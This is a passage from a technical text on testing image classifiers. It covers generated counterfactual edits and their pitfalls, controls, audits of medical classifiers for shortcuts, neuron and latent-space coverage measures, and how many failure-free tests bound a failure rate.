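A generator may also fail to produce the full variety of real images. When Kelly and colleagues used a GAN to turn brain scans labelled "no tumour" into ones labelled "tumour", the results resembled one another much more than the originals had. The GAN had apparently learned to turn every scan into nearly the same picture. If the classifier's label changes in such a case, the change shows how the classifier responds to that picture, but it is little evidence about the patient's scan or any particular feature.

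Adversarial noise is the least visible problem. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) at first trained their generator to change the classifier's label while staying close to the original pixel values. The generator learned to meet both objectives by adding imperceptible noise. In a less extreme case, a visible edit and hidden noise could occur together, and a tester would attribute the whole effect to the visible edit.

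Bender and colleagues, in their work on editing along CLIP's directions, test for adversarial noise by retraining the classifier and checking whether the edited images change the new network's label too. The non-adversarial rate is the fraction of label changes that carry over, so 80 out of 100 gives a rate of 0.8. Noise tailored to one set of weights should fail this test. However, the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that separately trained networks can learn the same faint patterns, so some adversarial noise will pass. An edit that fails may still reveal a real fault in the original network, because networks that differ only in their random seed can rely on different features.

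It is also risky to judge how well a generator fits the data by how convincing the resulting explanations are, so the fit needs a separate test. In *GRAIL* (2026), which concerns time series, the generator's uncertainty estimates were badly calibrated on the data for which the explanations scored as most faithful.

### Faithful edits, and edits without a generator

Chowdhury and colleagues list six criteria for good counterfactual images. The images should receive the intended label, look real, stay close to the original, change few features, and differ from each other. They should also be faithful, meaning consistent with what the classifier has learned. Images that meet the other five criteria can still misrepresent the classifier if they are not faithful.

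Bender and colleagues define faithfulness more precisely by three conditions: the image is realistic, slightly altered versions of it keep the new label, and the change points straight across the classifier's decision boundary. Nobody can check these directly for photographs, so the researchers use substitutes such as the non-adversarial rate. The third condition alone would favour pixel attacks, which also follow the gradient, so it makes sense only with the other two.

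Chowdhury and colleagues try to achieve faithfulness by planning the edit inside the classifier. Let $z$ be the activations that enter its last layer, and let $w$ and $b$ be the differences between the weights and biases of two classes, such as 9 and 4. The gap between the two logits is then $w\cdot z + b$, and the shortest route to the other class is

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w\cdot z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

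This multiplies the gap between the two classes by $1-2k$. If "4" leads "9" by 6 at $k = 0$, the two are level at $k = 0.5$, and "9" leads by 6 at $k = 1$. A generator then draws an image for each step, so the digit changes gradually from one to the other. The path comes from the classifier, but the generator is trained separately and still draws the images, so this approach reduces the generator's influence without removing it.

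Kelly and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another, and use no generator at all:

1. Take a scan that the classifier labels "no tumour" and find the most similar one that it labels "tumour".
2. By masking parts of the second scan, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label "tumour", and record their values.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the first scan and move its pixel values towards the recorded ones, a little at a time.
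4. Stop when the label changes. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

The best version changed the label of 85 percent of 560 brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and its edits were smaller than those of a GAN and a diffusion model. On skin lesions, it again did best when only small changes were allowed, but the generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

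This removes the generator's bias but not every artefact, since a patch of shifted grey values may not resemble anything in a real scan. It also identifies a location and some pixel values rather than a feature, so a doctor still has to judge whether the patch looks like a tumour. If it does, the classifier was right to change its answer.

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, edit a photograph's embedding instead of its pixels. The embedding is a list of numbers computed by a pretrained model that can process both pictures and text, and their classifier uses it to decide whether the photograph is private. To test the influence of a baby in the photograph, they subtract the direction for "baby" from the embedding and run the classifier again. This causes no blur, but it also weakens related ideas such as "one year old". Adding and subtracting concepts this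 way is also approximate. The embedding of two concepts written together had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61 with the sum of their separate embeddings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method works only for classifiers that take such embeddings as input.

### Do the tested images represent those in use?

An average effect depends on which images are in the test set. Suppose a classifier relies on glasses only in dark images, where they raise its score by 0.40. If 10 percent of the test images are dark, the average effect is 0.04. For a night-time camera with 80 percent dark images, it is 0.32.

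The editing process can skew the sample. Testers usually drop images that the generator can't reconstruct well enough for the classifier to recognise, and the few that remain, as with the VAE's teddy bears, may not be typical.

A single pair of images that differ only in the edited feature can show that the classifier relies on that feature in at least one case, which is sometimes all a tester needs to know. To estimate how often the reliance matters, the tester should report the effect separately for conditions such as light and dark, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use.

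The number also depends on the size of the edit and on whether it measures a change in scores or logits. Even an accurate number doesn't show that anything is wrong with the classifier, which may be right to rely on the feature. Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual explanation "true" if the altered feature really determines the label, as the mouth does for smiling, and "false" if it doesn't.

### Controls

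With a few extra comparisons, a tester can find out how far the premises hold. The invented figures below are for the age classifier.

| Images compared | Average change in the "over 50" score |
|---|---|
| Photograph and its unedited reconstruction | +0.06 |
| Reconstruction, and the same with the eye region redrawn without glasses | +0.03 |
| Reconstruction, and the same with a different shirt | +0.02 |
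| Reconstruction, and the same with glasses added | +0.30 |
| Real photographs of the same people without and with glasses | +0.21 |

Redrawing the eyes accounts for 0.03 of the 0.30. The real pairs suggest that glasses contribute about 0.21, and the remaining 0.06 probably comes from something else the generator changed along with the glasses.

*Peel, Don't Whack* uses null edits like the one in the second row. To match an edit to one region, the editor redraws that region from a description of what is already there. To match an edit to the whole image, such as new weather, the editor makes the picture slightly brighter or blurrier. Changes in the classifier's output after these null edits show how much the editing process alone affects it. The shirt edit serves a similar purpose, but if it had moved the score a lot, the tester wouldn't know whether the cause was the generator or a classifier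 that relies on shirts.

Pairs of real photographs are the best control where they are possible. In the robot-arm photographs used by Locatello and colleagues, two pictures can differ only in the position of one joint and the colour of the background. A tester can just as easily photograph the same person with and without glasses. But many features, such as a person's age, can't be changed between two photographs while everything else stays the same, so a tester has to rely on other checks for those.

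*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three of these from Pearl's theory of causality. Let $F(x, a, a')$ be the image $x$ after an edit that changes a feature from $a$ to $a'$. Composition requires that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing. Reversibility requires that undoing an edit restores the original. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures the violations as

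$$\|x - F(x,a,a)\|_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - F(F(x,a,a'),a',a)\|_1.$$

Effectiveness requires that the feature takes the new value. Composition, reversibility and effectiveness are all necessary because, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a useless model that always returned the original image would score perfectly on composition and reversibility.

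Effectiveness is the hardest to measure without bias. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that measuring it ideally requires an oracle, and that researchers use a second classifier instead. If that classifier has learned to associate glasses with age, it may report glasses on a face that was only made older. People, or a vision-language model as in Detect, can check a sample of its answers.

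A tester can check the whole procedure by using classifiers with planted faults, as Goyal and colleagues did with coloured bars and Dunn and colleagues did with palaces. The tester also needs classifiers trained to ignore the feature, because a method that always reports reliance would find every planted fault.

### Why an unchanged output proves little

If adding glasses leaves the score at 0.30, the classifier may ignore glasses, or the edit may have failed. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes how a generator can learn to ignore the feature it receives as input, so that switching "glasses" on changes nothing in the picture. The score will then stay the same whatever the classifier relies on.

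A classifier can also rely on a feature even when removing it doesn't change the output, because another feature is enough on its own. Imagine a classifier that outputs "over 50" if it finds either glasses or grey hair. For a photo of a grey-haired man with glasses, the output changes only if a tester both removes the glasses and darkens the hair. A tester who changes one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither, unless the sample included people with only one of them.

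An edit may change the feature but cover too little of its range. Thin metal frames might have no effect where thick black ones would, and a generator trained on few pictures of thick frames may never draw them. Similarly, when the search by Kelly and colleagues fails, it shows only that none of the rectangles and pixel values tested changed the label. Saturated softmax scores can also hide an effect, as can averaging.

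An unchanged output is good evidence that a classifier does not rely on a feature, such as glasses, when the tester has confirmed that the feature changed, varied it over the range expected in use, and tried it together with the features most likely to replace it. The same procedure should also have detected a reliance on glasses that was deliberately planted in a classifier and was just large enough to matter. Even then, the result only sets an upper limit on the effect under the tested conditions, so a smaller effect may remain.

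## Audits of medical classifiers with generated images

Medical images are a hard test for generative methods because checking the edits takes expertise. If an edit adds fluid to the lungs in an X-ray, it takes a radiologist to check whether the heart also became slightly larger, whereas anyone can check whether adding glasses to a photograph of a face also added wrinkles. A wrong conclusion about a medical classifier could harm patients.

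### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the printed text, predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation to find out what such classifiers learn.

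Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The second drew on more similar sources, with 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation with an expanded version of the study, gives these AUCs:

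| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60 percent. Nine other network designs, some built specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse on the other dataset.

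The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This makes it less likely that the drop was due to differences in how clearly the images showed disease. X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs, whereas a positive laboratory test was enough for the label in the Spanish data.

To see how the two classes differed, they trained a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. One generator, $G$, makes an ordinary X-ray $x$ resemble the COVID-19 images, and another, $F$, does the reverse for a COVID-19 X-ray $y$. To keep each patient recognisable, training also penalises

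$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1,$$

so that translating an image there and back returns roughly the original.

The GANs made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease. They also often added or removed text and left and right markers, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image, which can depend on the patient's position.

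CycleGANs are trained without the COVID-19 classifiers, so these are differences between the sets of images, which the classifiers may or may not rely on. The classifiers reliably gave the translated images the new label, which means that the GANs had changed most of what the classifiers relied on. But a GAN makes all its changes at once, so this result can't show which of them mattered.

The researchers therefore edited real X-rays by hand, swapping the markers between a COVID-19 image and an ordinary one. They measured the output in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the COVID-19 score. The ordinary image's log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised its score from about one in a million to almost 50 percent. The COVID-19 image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but its score was still about 99 percent.

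As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's output as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the other image's output more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the log odds by about 6.5. Both effects also appeared in a random sample of images.

DeGrave cropped the X-rays to the central 75 percent to remove the markers and retrained the network, but performance on the other dataset did not improve, probably because other shortcuts remained. Training on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period helped more. A network trained this way, with only about a twentieth as many images, reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the original Spanish data.

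Even 0.80 may overstate how well a network recognises the disease, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both of the original datasets, and the same type of network could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly on either one. This does not prove that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on sex.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier. It found that image sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as text markers.

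### Asking dermatologists what changed

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The test images were ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Dermatologists described the generated images, because the features that matter in a skin lesion often overlap and many have specialist names.

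In this study, the generator trains together with the classifier under test. It makes two versions of each image, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Comparing these two versions, instead of comparing each with the original, reduces the influence of generator artefacts. The researchers also modified an existing method so that the generator learns to change a feature only if the change moves the classifier's output in the intended direction. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type.

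The review worked as follows:

1. The team discarded pairs that did not receive the intended labels, or in which dermatologists saw artefacts.
2. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs, blinded and in random order.
3. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma.
4. They then listed the differences in their own words, without a fixed set of options.

After thousands of images, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. The table gives some of the main findings.

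| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images | Known sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Known sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | May reflect sun exposure, a risk factor, but not part of diagnostic guidelines |
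| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | May reveal where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker skin around the lesion | Differs between classifiers | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker skin around the lesion | Towards malignant in photographs | No established use in diagnosis |

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs. It was most prominent for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The generator can't separate skin tone from lighting, so the classifiers may rely on one or the other. Either would be a problem because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

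To check one of these findings on real images, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. The effects went in the same direction as with the generated images. A pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to output "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to output "malignant".

The sizes of the effects did not match in the same way. The dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for a third classifier, in 42 percent of its pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most, lowering its output by up to 0.17. How often a feature appears in the dermatologists' lists also depends on what the generator tends to change and what people notice, so the lists are poor evidence of how much a feature matters, though they are good evidence of which features matter and in which direction.

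Relying on sensible features does not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma's choices of which image looked more malignant matched the dermatologists' most often, but other classifiers were more accurate. All five performed poorly on the one set of photographs that none had been trained on.

### Why masks matter

A dermatologist may notice that an edit also changed the background, but preventing such changes is better. RadEdit (2024), a diffusion-based editor for chest X-rays, restricts the edit to an area that a person has marked. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces unrelated artefacts, such as medical devices, that appear in the edited image.

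Masks also let testers simulate a distribution shift for which they have few real images. One example is the earlier classifier that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube. With a mask that covers the lung but not the tube, an editing model can remove the disease and leave the tube. If the classifier still outputs "collapsed lung", it is relying on the tube. Without a mask, the editing model might remove the tube as well, because the tube and the disease usually occur together in its training images. The classifier would then change its answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had recognised the disease.

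*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects on 1,000 X-rays. Each editor had to add or remove a pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs), and other classifiers checked the results.

| Editor | Effusion changed as intended | Apparent sex unchanged | Average error in apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|
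| Text prompt, no mask (SDXL) | 77.6% | 68.0% | 15 years |
| RadEdit with a mask | 56.6% | 97.2% | 7 years |
| RadEdit with explicit settings, no mask | 68.2% | 97.6% | 5 years |

The text-only editor changed the patient's apparent sex in about a third of the images. It also raised the age classifier's error well above the usual level of about five years on unedited X-rays. SDXL and RadEdit are different models, so the mask may not explain the whole difference. The masked editor failed to change the effusion in more than 40 percent of cases, and a tester who did not check this would underestimate how much a classifier relies on effusion.

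For the last row, the researchers replaced RadEdit's text prompts with separate inputs for effusion, sex, age and the direction of the X-ray. This preserved the other features about as well as a mask did, without anyone having to mark an area on each image. It also works for features that affect the whole image, such as age, where a mask is of little use.

### RoentMod and its readers

RoentMod edits chest X-rays without masks. It adds some noise to a real X-ray, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on X-rays, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The method combines two existing models and needs no further training.

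Cooke and colleagues used it to add each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays, and two radiology readers each assessed 400 of the resulting images without seeing the prompts. The readers considered 745 of the 800 images realistic. For six of the findings, they saw the requested finding in 89 to 99 percent of images. They saw emphysema in only 76 percent and lung nodules in only 70 percent, so the researchers dropped those two findings.

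The 93 percent figure for realism is probably too high. Comments about realism were optional, and the researchers later converted them into a yes-or-no score, so an image passed unless a reader objected. The researchers also didn't mix in any real X-rays, so we don't know how often the readers would have called a real one artificial.

A realistic appearance is also weak evidence that an image is suitable for an audit. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) reports that radiologists rarely identified synthetic X-rays when they saw them one at a time. Experts can therefore miss traces of the generator that might still affect a classifier, a possibility Cooke and colleagues acknowledge.

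The readers' list of findings is more useful because it revealed side effects. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the images meant to gain only fluid in the lungs (edema). That combination is medically plausible, but an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50 percent of the images for each of the other findings.

The researchers then tested four published models that each detect many diseases. Adding one finding to a normal X-ray tended to raise the models' scores for other findings too. This effect was weakest overall in the Ark+ model, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all findings, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to others.

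Some of these increases are correct, since the editor often did enlarge the heart. Others may come from the generator. Two of the models tended to predict edema in the edited images whichever finding the researchers had asked for. This could be a shortcut, but RoentMod sometimes added edema by mistake, and a faint trace of the editing process might also look like edema. The audit compared edited images with the originals, so it can't separate these explanations. X-rays regenerated without an added finding would have helped to do so.

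The researchers then trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. On real images from the NIH and from the hospital whose X-rays had trained the generator, its AUC was 3 to 19 percent higher than that of a published model trained only on real NIH images. On images from other sources, its AUC was 1 to 11 percent higher for five of six findings, but models trained on much larger collections still did better on these.

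The new model reacted much less to added findings, but it had learned to underestimate a second disease when it had already detected one, because each synthetic image was supposed to gain only one finding. A hospital would need to fix this before using the model, because many patients have several conditions.

### Changing only the imaging view

In September 2026, Xing and colleagues published an audit in which they controlled how strongly a spurious feature was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. The classifier was trained to detect pleural effusion, and the spurious feature was the direction of the X-rays, which pass through the chest either from front to back (AP) or from back to front (PA). Patients who are too ill to stand usually get an AP image, so effusion is usually more common in AP images. The researchers reversed this pattern by making effusion more common in PA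 images.

The researchers created training sets at ten levels of bias, from 0.50 to 0.95, and trained classifiers on each. They then used a generative model to change the view of every test image. As a control, they flipped the original images, moved them slightly or altered their colours, without changing the view.

The share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11 percent at the lowest level of bias to 47 percent at the highest, while the rate for the control images stayed flat. On the original images, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The table gives exact results for three levels from a related experiment that also tested ways to repair the classifier.

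| Bias level | Effusion in AP / PA training images | Predictions changed | AUC, original images | AUC, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0% | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3% | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |

The 59.3 percent figure is less certain than the others because results varied widely between the five classifiers trained at that level, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. At the highest bias, the classifier was hardly better than guessing once the view had changed.

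The AUC was 0.093 lower on the altered images at the lowest level of bias and 0.172 lower at the highest. The gap at the lowest level may come from damage by the generator, although some bias was present even there, as the second column shows. The control images never passed through the generator, so comparing against them can't separate the two causes. The increase in the gap from level to level is better evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers used the same generator throughout and changed only the training data.

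Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy measures miss this shortcut, but the AUC on original images fell from 0.841 to 0.703, which was some warning. The fall was probably visible because the test images were much less biased than the training images at the highest bias level. With equally biased test images, the view alone would have given an AUC of about 0.96. A developer with only one classifier might still have missed the shortcut, since an AUC of 0.703 could simply mean that the task is hard, whereas a 59 percent change rate is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the view.

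Adding generated images with the view changed to the training data reduced the change rate on generated images at the highest bias from 59.3 to 11.5 percent. The researchers used different versions of their generator for training and for the audit, so that the classifier couldn't pass by learning the quirks of one generator. On the original images, however, the AUC rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, far less than the variation between training runs. Repeating X-rays from the rare groups raised it to 0.734. There is little evidence yet that adding the generated images would help real patients.

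### How far to trust each audit

The four audits differ in who judged the generated images, whether anyone knew what the classifier relied on, and whether real images confirmed the result.

| Audit | Who judged the generated images | Was the truth known? | Check on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | The researchers | No, but the data made shortcuts very likely | Other hospitals, and markers swapped between real X-rays |
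| Skin lesions | Two dermatologists | No | Colour shifts only |
| RoentMod | Two radiology readers | No | Accuracy after retraining |
| Imaging view | Other classifiers | Largely, because the researchers planted the bias | Accuracy only |

For the skin lesions, physicians had to decide whether a feature such as brown spots was medically relevant. Classifiers can assess far more images, but their results vary. When Xing and colleagues had six public classifiers assess the same edited X-rays, the share classified as showing the intended change in effusion ranged from 32.0 to 47.2 percent, depending on the classifier. The classifiers largely agreed on which editing method worked best, so they are more useful for comparing generators than for measuring how well a single generator works.

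The imaging-view audit is the best evidence that the method can detect a shortcut, because its results tracked a bias of known strength. For the skin-lesion classifiers and the four models tested with RoentMod, nobody knows how many shortcuts the audits missed or how many of the reported ones were false.

The COVID-19 study gives the strongest evidence that classifiers rely on a particular feature. Swapping the markers changed the output without the use of a generative model, and random patches rarely had as large an effect. The classifiers also did much worse on data from other hospitals. Training on RoentMod's synthetic images improved accuracy on real X-rays, but this doesn't confirm that the classifiers relied on any specific shortcut.

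A tester could check the imaging-view result in a similar way, by comparing the classifier's outputs for patients who had both types of X-ray within a few hours. The patient's position would also differ between the two images, and the illness might have changed slightly, but no generator would have altered either image.

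## How much testing is enough

The medical audits can show that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, but a hospital can't use them to decide when to stop testing. One approach is to measure coverage, the share of the network or of the input space that the tests have reached. Another is to run enough random tests to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. A third is to prove that no failure exists within a defined set of inputs. These approaches provide different kinds of evidence. For example, a classifier can fail often on a test set that achieves full coverage.

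### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests execute, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T) = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

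Here $T$ is the set of test images, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, scaled to between 0 and 1 within the neuron's layer.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example of neuron coverage, the share of neurons that test inputs push above a threshold. One input pushes four neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage is 67 percent at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75. If a second input pushes a different neuron above 0.75, coverage at that threshold rises to 33 percent. If it pushes only the same neuron above 0.75, coverage stays at 17 percent.

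The threshold matters just as much in real networks. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the coverage of one 121-layer network was 96 percent with a threshold of 0 and 0.16 percent with a threshold of 0.75.

The comparison with program code is also weak. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass uses much the same neurons for every cow in a field. Ordinary photographs can activate all of those neurons without revealing the fault.

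*DeepXplore* searched for images that both raised coverage and made similar networks disagree. Its tests had 34.4 percent higher coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked images. This doesn't show that coverage helped to find failures, because the search also looked for disagreements directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes the same objection to earlier positive results, attributing the faults found mainly to the search for adversarial examples.

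Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly. They took two pixel attacks, one of them PGD, and added a term that spreads activation more evenly across the neurons of a layer. They varied the term's weight to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks, and compared each set's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Images in sets with higher coverage also tended to look less natural.

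The added term competes with the attack, which may explain some of the negative correlations. Attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time without the term and 35 percent at its highest weight. The study is therefore good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about using coverage to judge photographs collected in other ways.

More sophisticated measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum, so that the tester knows when to stop. They examined Neural Coverage, a leading newer measure based on how much the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5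 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set is no worse.

The rule proposed for Neural Coverage ignores any test that doesn't raise the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. On ImageNet, shuffling the same test images changed the score by up to 10 percent. The measure also has no maximum. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues add that a test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage. They would prefer to compare coverage measures on real faults that developers have encountered, but no comprehensive collection of these exists yet.

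### Dividing a latent space into cells

Neuron coverage depends on the classifier, so a developer has to measure it again after every retraining. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measure coverage in the latent space of a VAE instead:

1. Train a VAE on the classifier's training images and encode them as codes of $d$ numbers.
2. Divide the range of each number into $k$ intervals that hold equal shares of the training images. This creates $k^d$ cells.
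3. Encode the test images and count the cells that contain at least one of them.

Coverage is the number of cells the tests reach divided by $k^d$, the total number of cells when each of a code's $d$ numbers is split into $k$ intervals. In one illustration, codes of two numbers with ten intervals each gave 100 cells, and a small set of test digits that deliberately excluded all 2s and 6s reached 34 of them. Decoding some of the empty cells produced 2s and 6s, so a tester could see what was missing, which they couldn't learn from an inactive neuron.

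However, the number of cells grows quickly. The main experiments used codes of seven numbers with five or six intervals each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. With five intervals, 10,000 tests can reach at most 13 percent of the cells, and with six, at most 4 percent.

To see whether this coverage helps find failures, Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of images in random order and kept only those that reached a new cell. For three networks that steer a car, 31 to 65 percent of the kept images revealed a failure, compared with 16 to 17 percent of randomly chosen ones. For CIFAR-10 there was almost no difference, and for MNIST the kept images revealed fewer failures than random ones. The driving images came from different conditions than the training data, which probably favoured selecting images for novelty.

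*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of tests needed by covering combinations of only a few latent coordinates at a time. Its VAE for digits has nine useful coordinates, each divided into 20 intervals of equal probability, which makes 512 billion cells. There are only 84 sets of three coordinates, each with 8,000 combinations of intervals, for a total of 672,000 combinations. Each code covers 84 of these, one from each set. About 14,700 generated images were enough to cover every combination that can occur within the region that holds 99 percent of the latent distribution.

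The method can also target rare codes, which lie in a thin shell of the latent space. For a shell that holds about one code in 10,000, it reached full coverage for digits in 74 seconds. Random sampling reached 88 percent after an hour and 1.5 billion codes.

CIT4DNN counts a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagree. The digit classifiers disagreed on 5 percent of the common images and 20 percent of those from the rare shell. Some of the rare digits may be ambiguous, though, and the researchers measured realism only for the common region. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses. The results for steering networks, which disagreed on 6 percent of the images in each region, support this.

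### A Bayesian network of hidden components

In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues return to the neurons inside the classifier, but study them in groups. They build on a method from *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021), which compresses a layer's outputs into a few numbers, for example by measuring the outputs along the directions in which they vary most. These numbers are the "latent features" of the title, but "components" is a clearer word because they need not match any feature a person could name.

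The method divides the range of each component into intervals. For example, a component might be below 2 for 70 percent of the training images and at or above 2 for the rest. The method then builds a Bayesian network, a set of tables that give the probability of each interval given the intervals of the components in the previous layer. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) uses these intervals to define a coverage criterion, which a test set meets if none of the intervals is rare among the tests.

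Alshareef and colleagues give more weight to some components than to others. They move one component to a neighbouring interval for every training image and measure the distance $d_f$ between the probabilities that the Bayesian network gives to the images before and after. The weight of component $f$ is

$$w_f = \frac{e^{d_f}}{\sum_{g} e^{d_g}}.$$

In an example with six components, the distances ranged from 0.142 to 0.448, and the weights from 0.14 to 0.19. The most sensitive component therefore has only about a third more weight than the least sensitive, although its distance is about three times as large.

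These weights describe the Bayesian network, whose probabilities can shift a lot without changing the classifier's label. Testers also have no decoder to show what kind of image would fill an uncovered interval.

### Conditions the generator has never seen

Full coverage of a latent space can leave much of the real world untested. CIT4DNN reached every three-way combination for images from a driving simulator, but only 27 percent of the dataset's test images had an image generated by the same VAE nearby. The figure was 75 percent for digits and 90 percent for runway images. A separate network's representation of the images determines what counts as nearby, so blur in the generated images may account for some of the gap.

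A condition missing from the training images is harder to notice. Suppose a tester trains a VAE only on daytime roads. The decoder has not learned to draw a road at night, so tests that reach every cell may include no night scenes. If the tester encodes a real night photograph, the encoder still returns a code, and the photograph counts towards a cell that represents some daytime scene. Coverage can be 100 percent with or without that photograph, so it doesn't show that the training images lacked night scenes.

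People who know the application therefore have to list the conditions that matter, such as darkness, snow or a new camera, without relying on the generator. The tester can then collect real images for each.

### Why 3,000 tests without a failure are needed

Suppose a classifier fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in use. If a tester draws $n$ of these inputs independently and at random, the probability that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is below 0.1 percent, the tester needs so many passes that a classifier with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would achieve them at most 5 percent of the time:

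$$0.999^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2.$$

The tester therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For any small failure rate $p$, the number of tests needed is $n \approx 3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3. A failure-rate limit of one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate is 0.1 percent or more, the tester will wrongly accept the classifier at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.1 percent. That chance also depends on how likely different failure rates were before the test.

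If one of the 2,995 tests fails, the claim no longer holds. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 4,740 tests. If the developer retrains the classifier to fix the failure, the tester has to start the count again with new images.

The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are often hard to meet:

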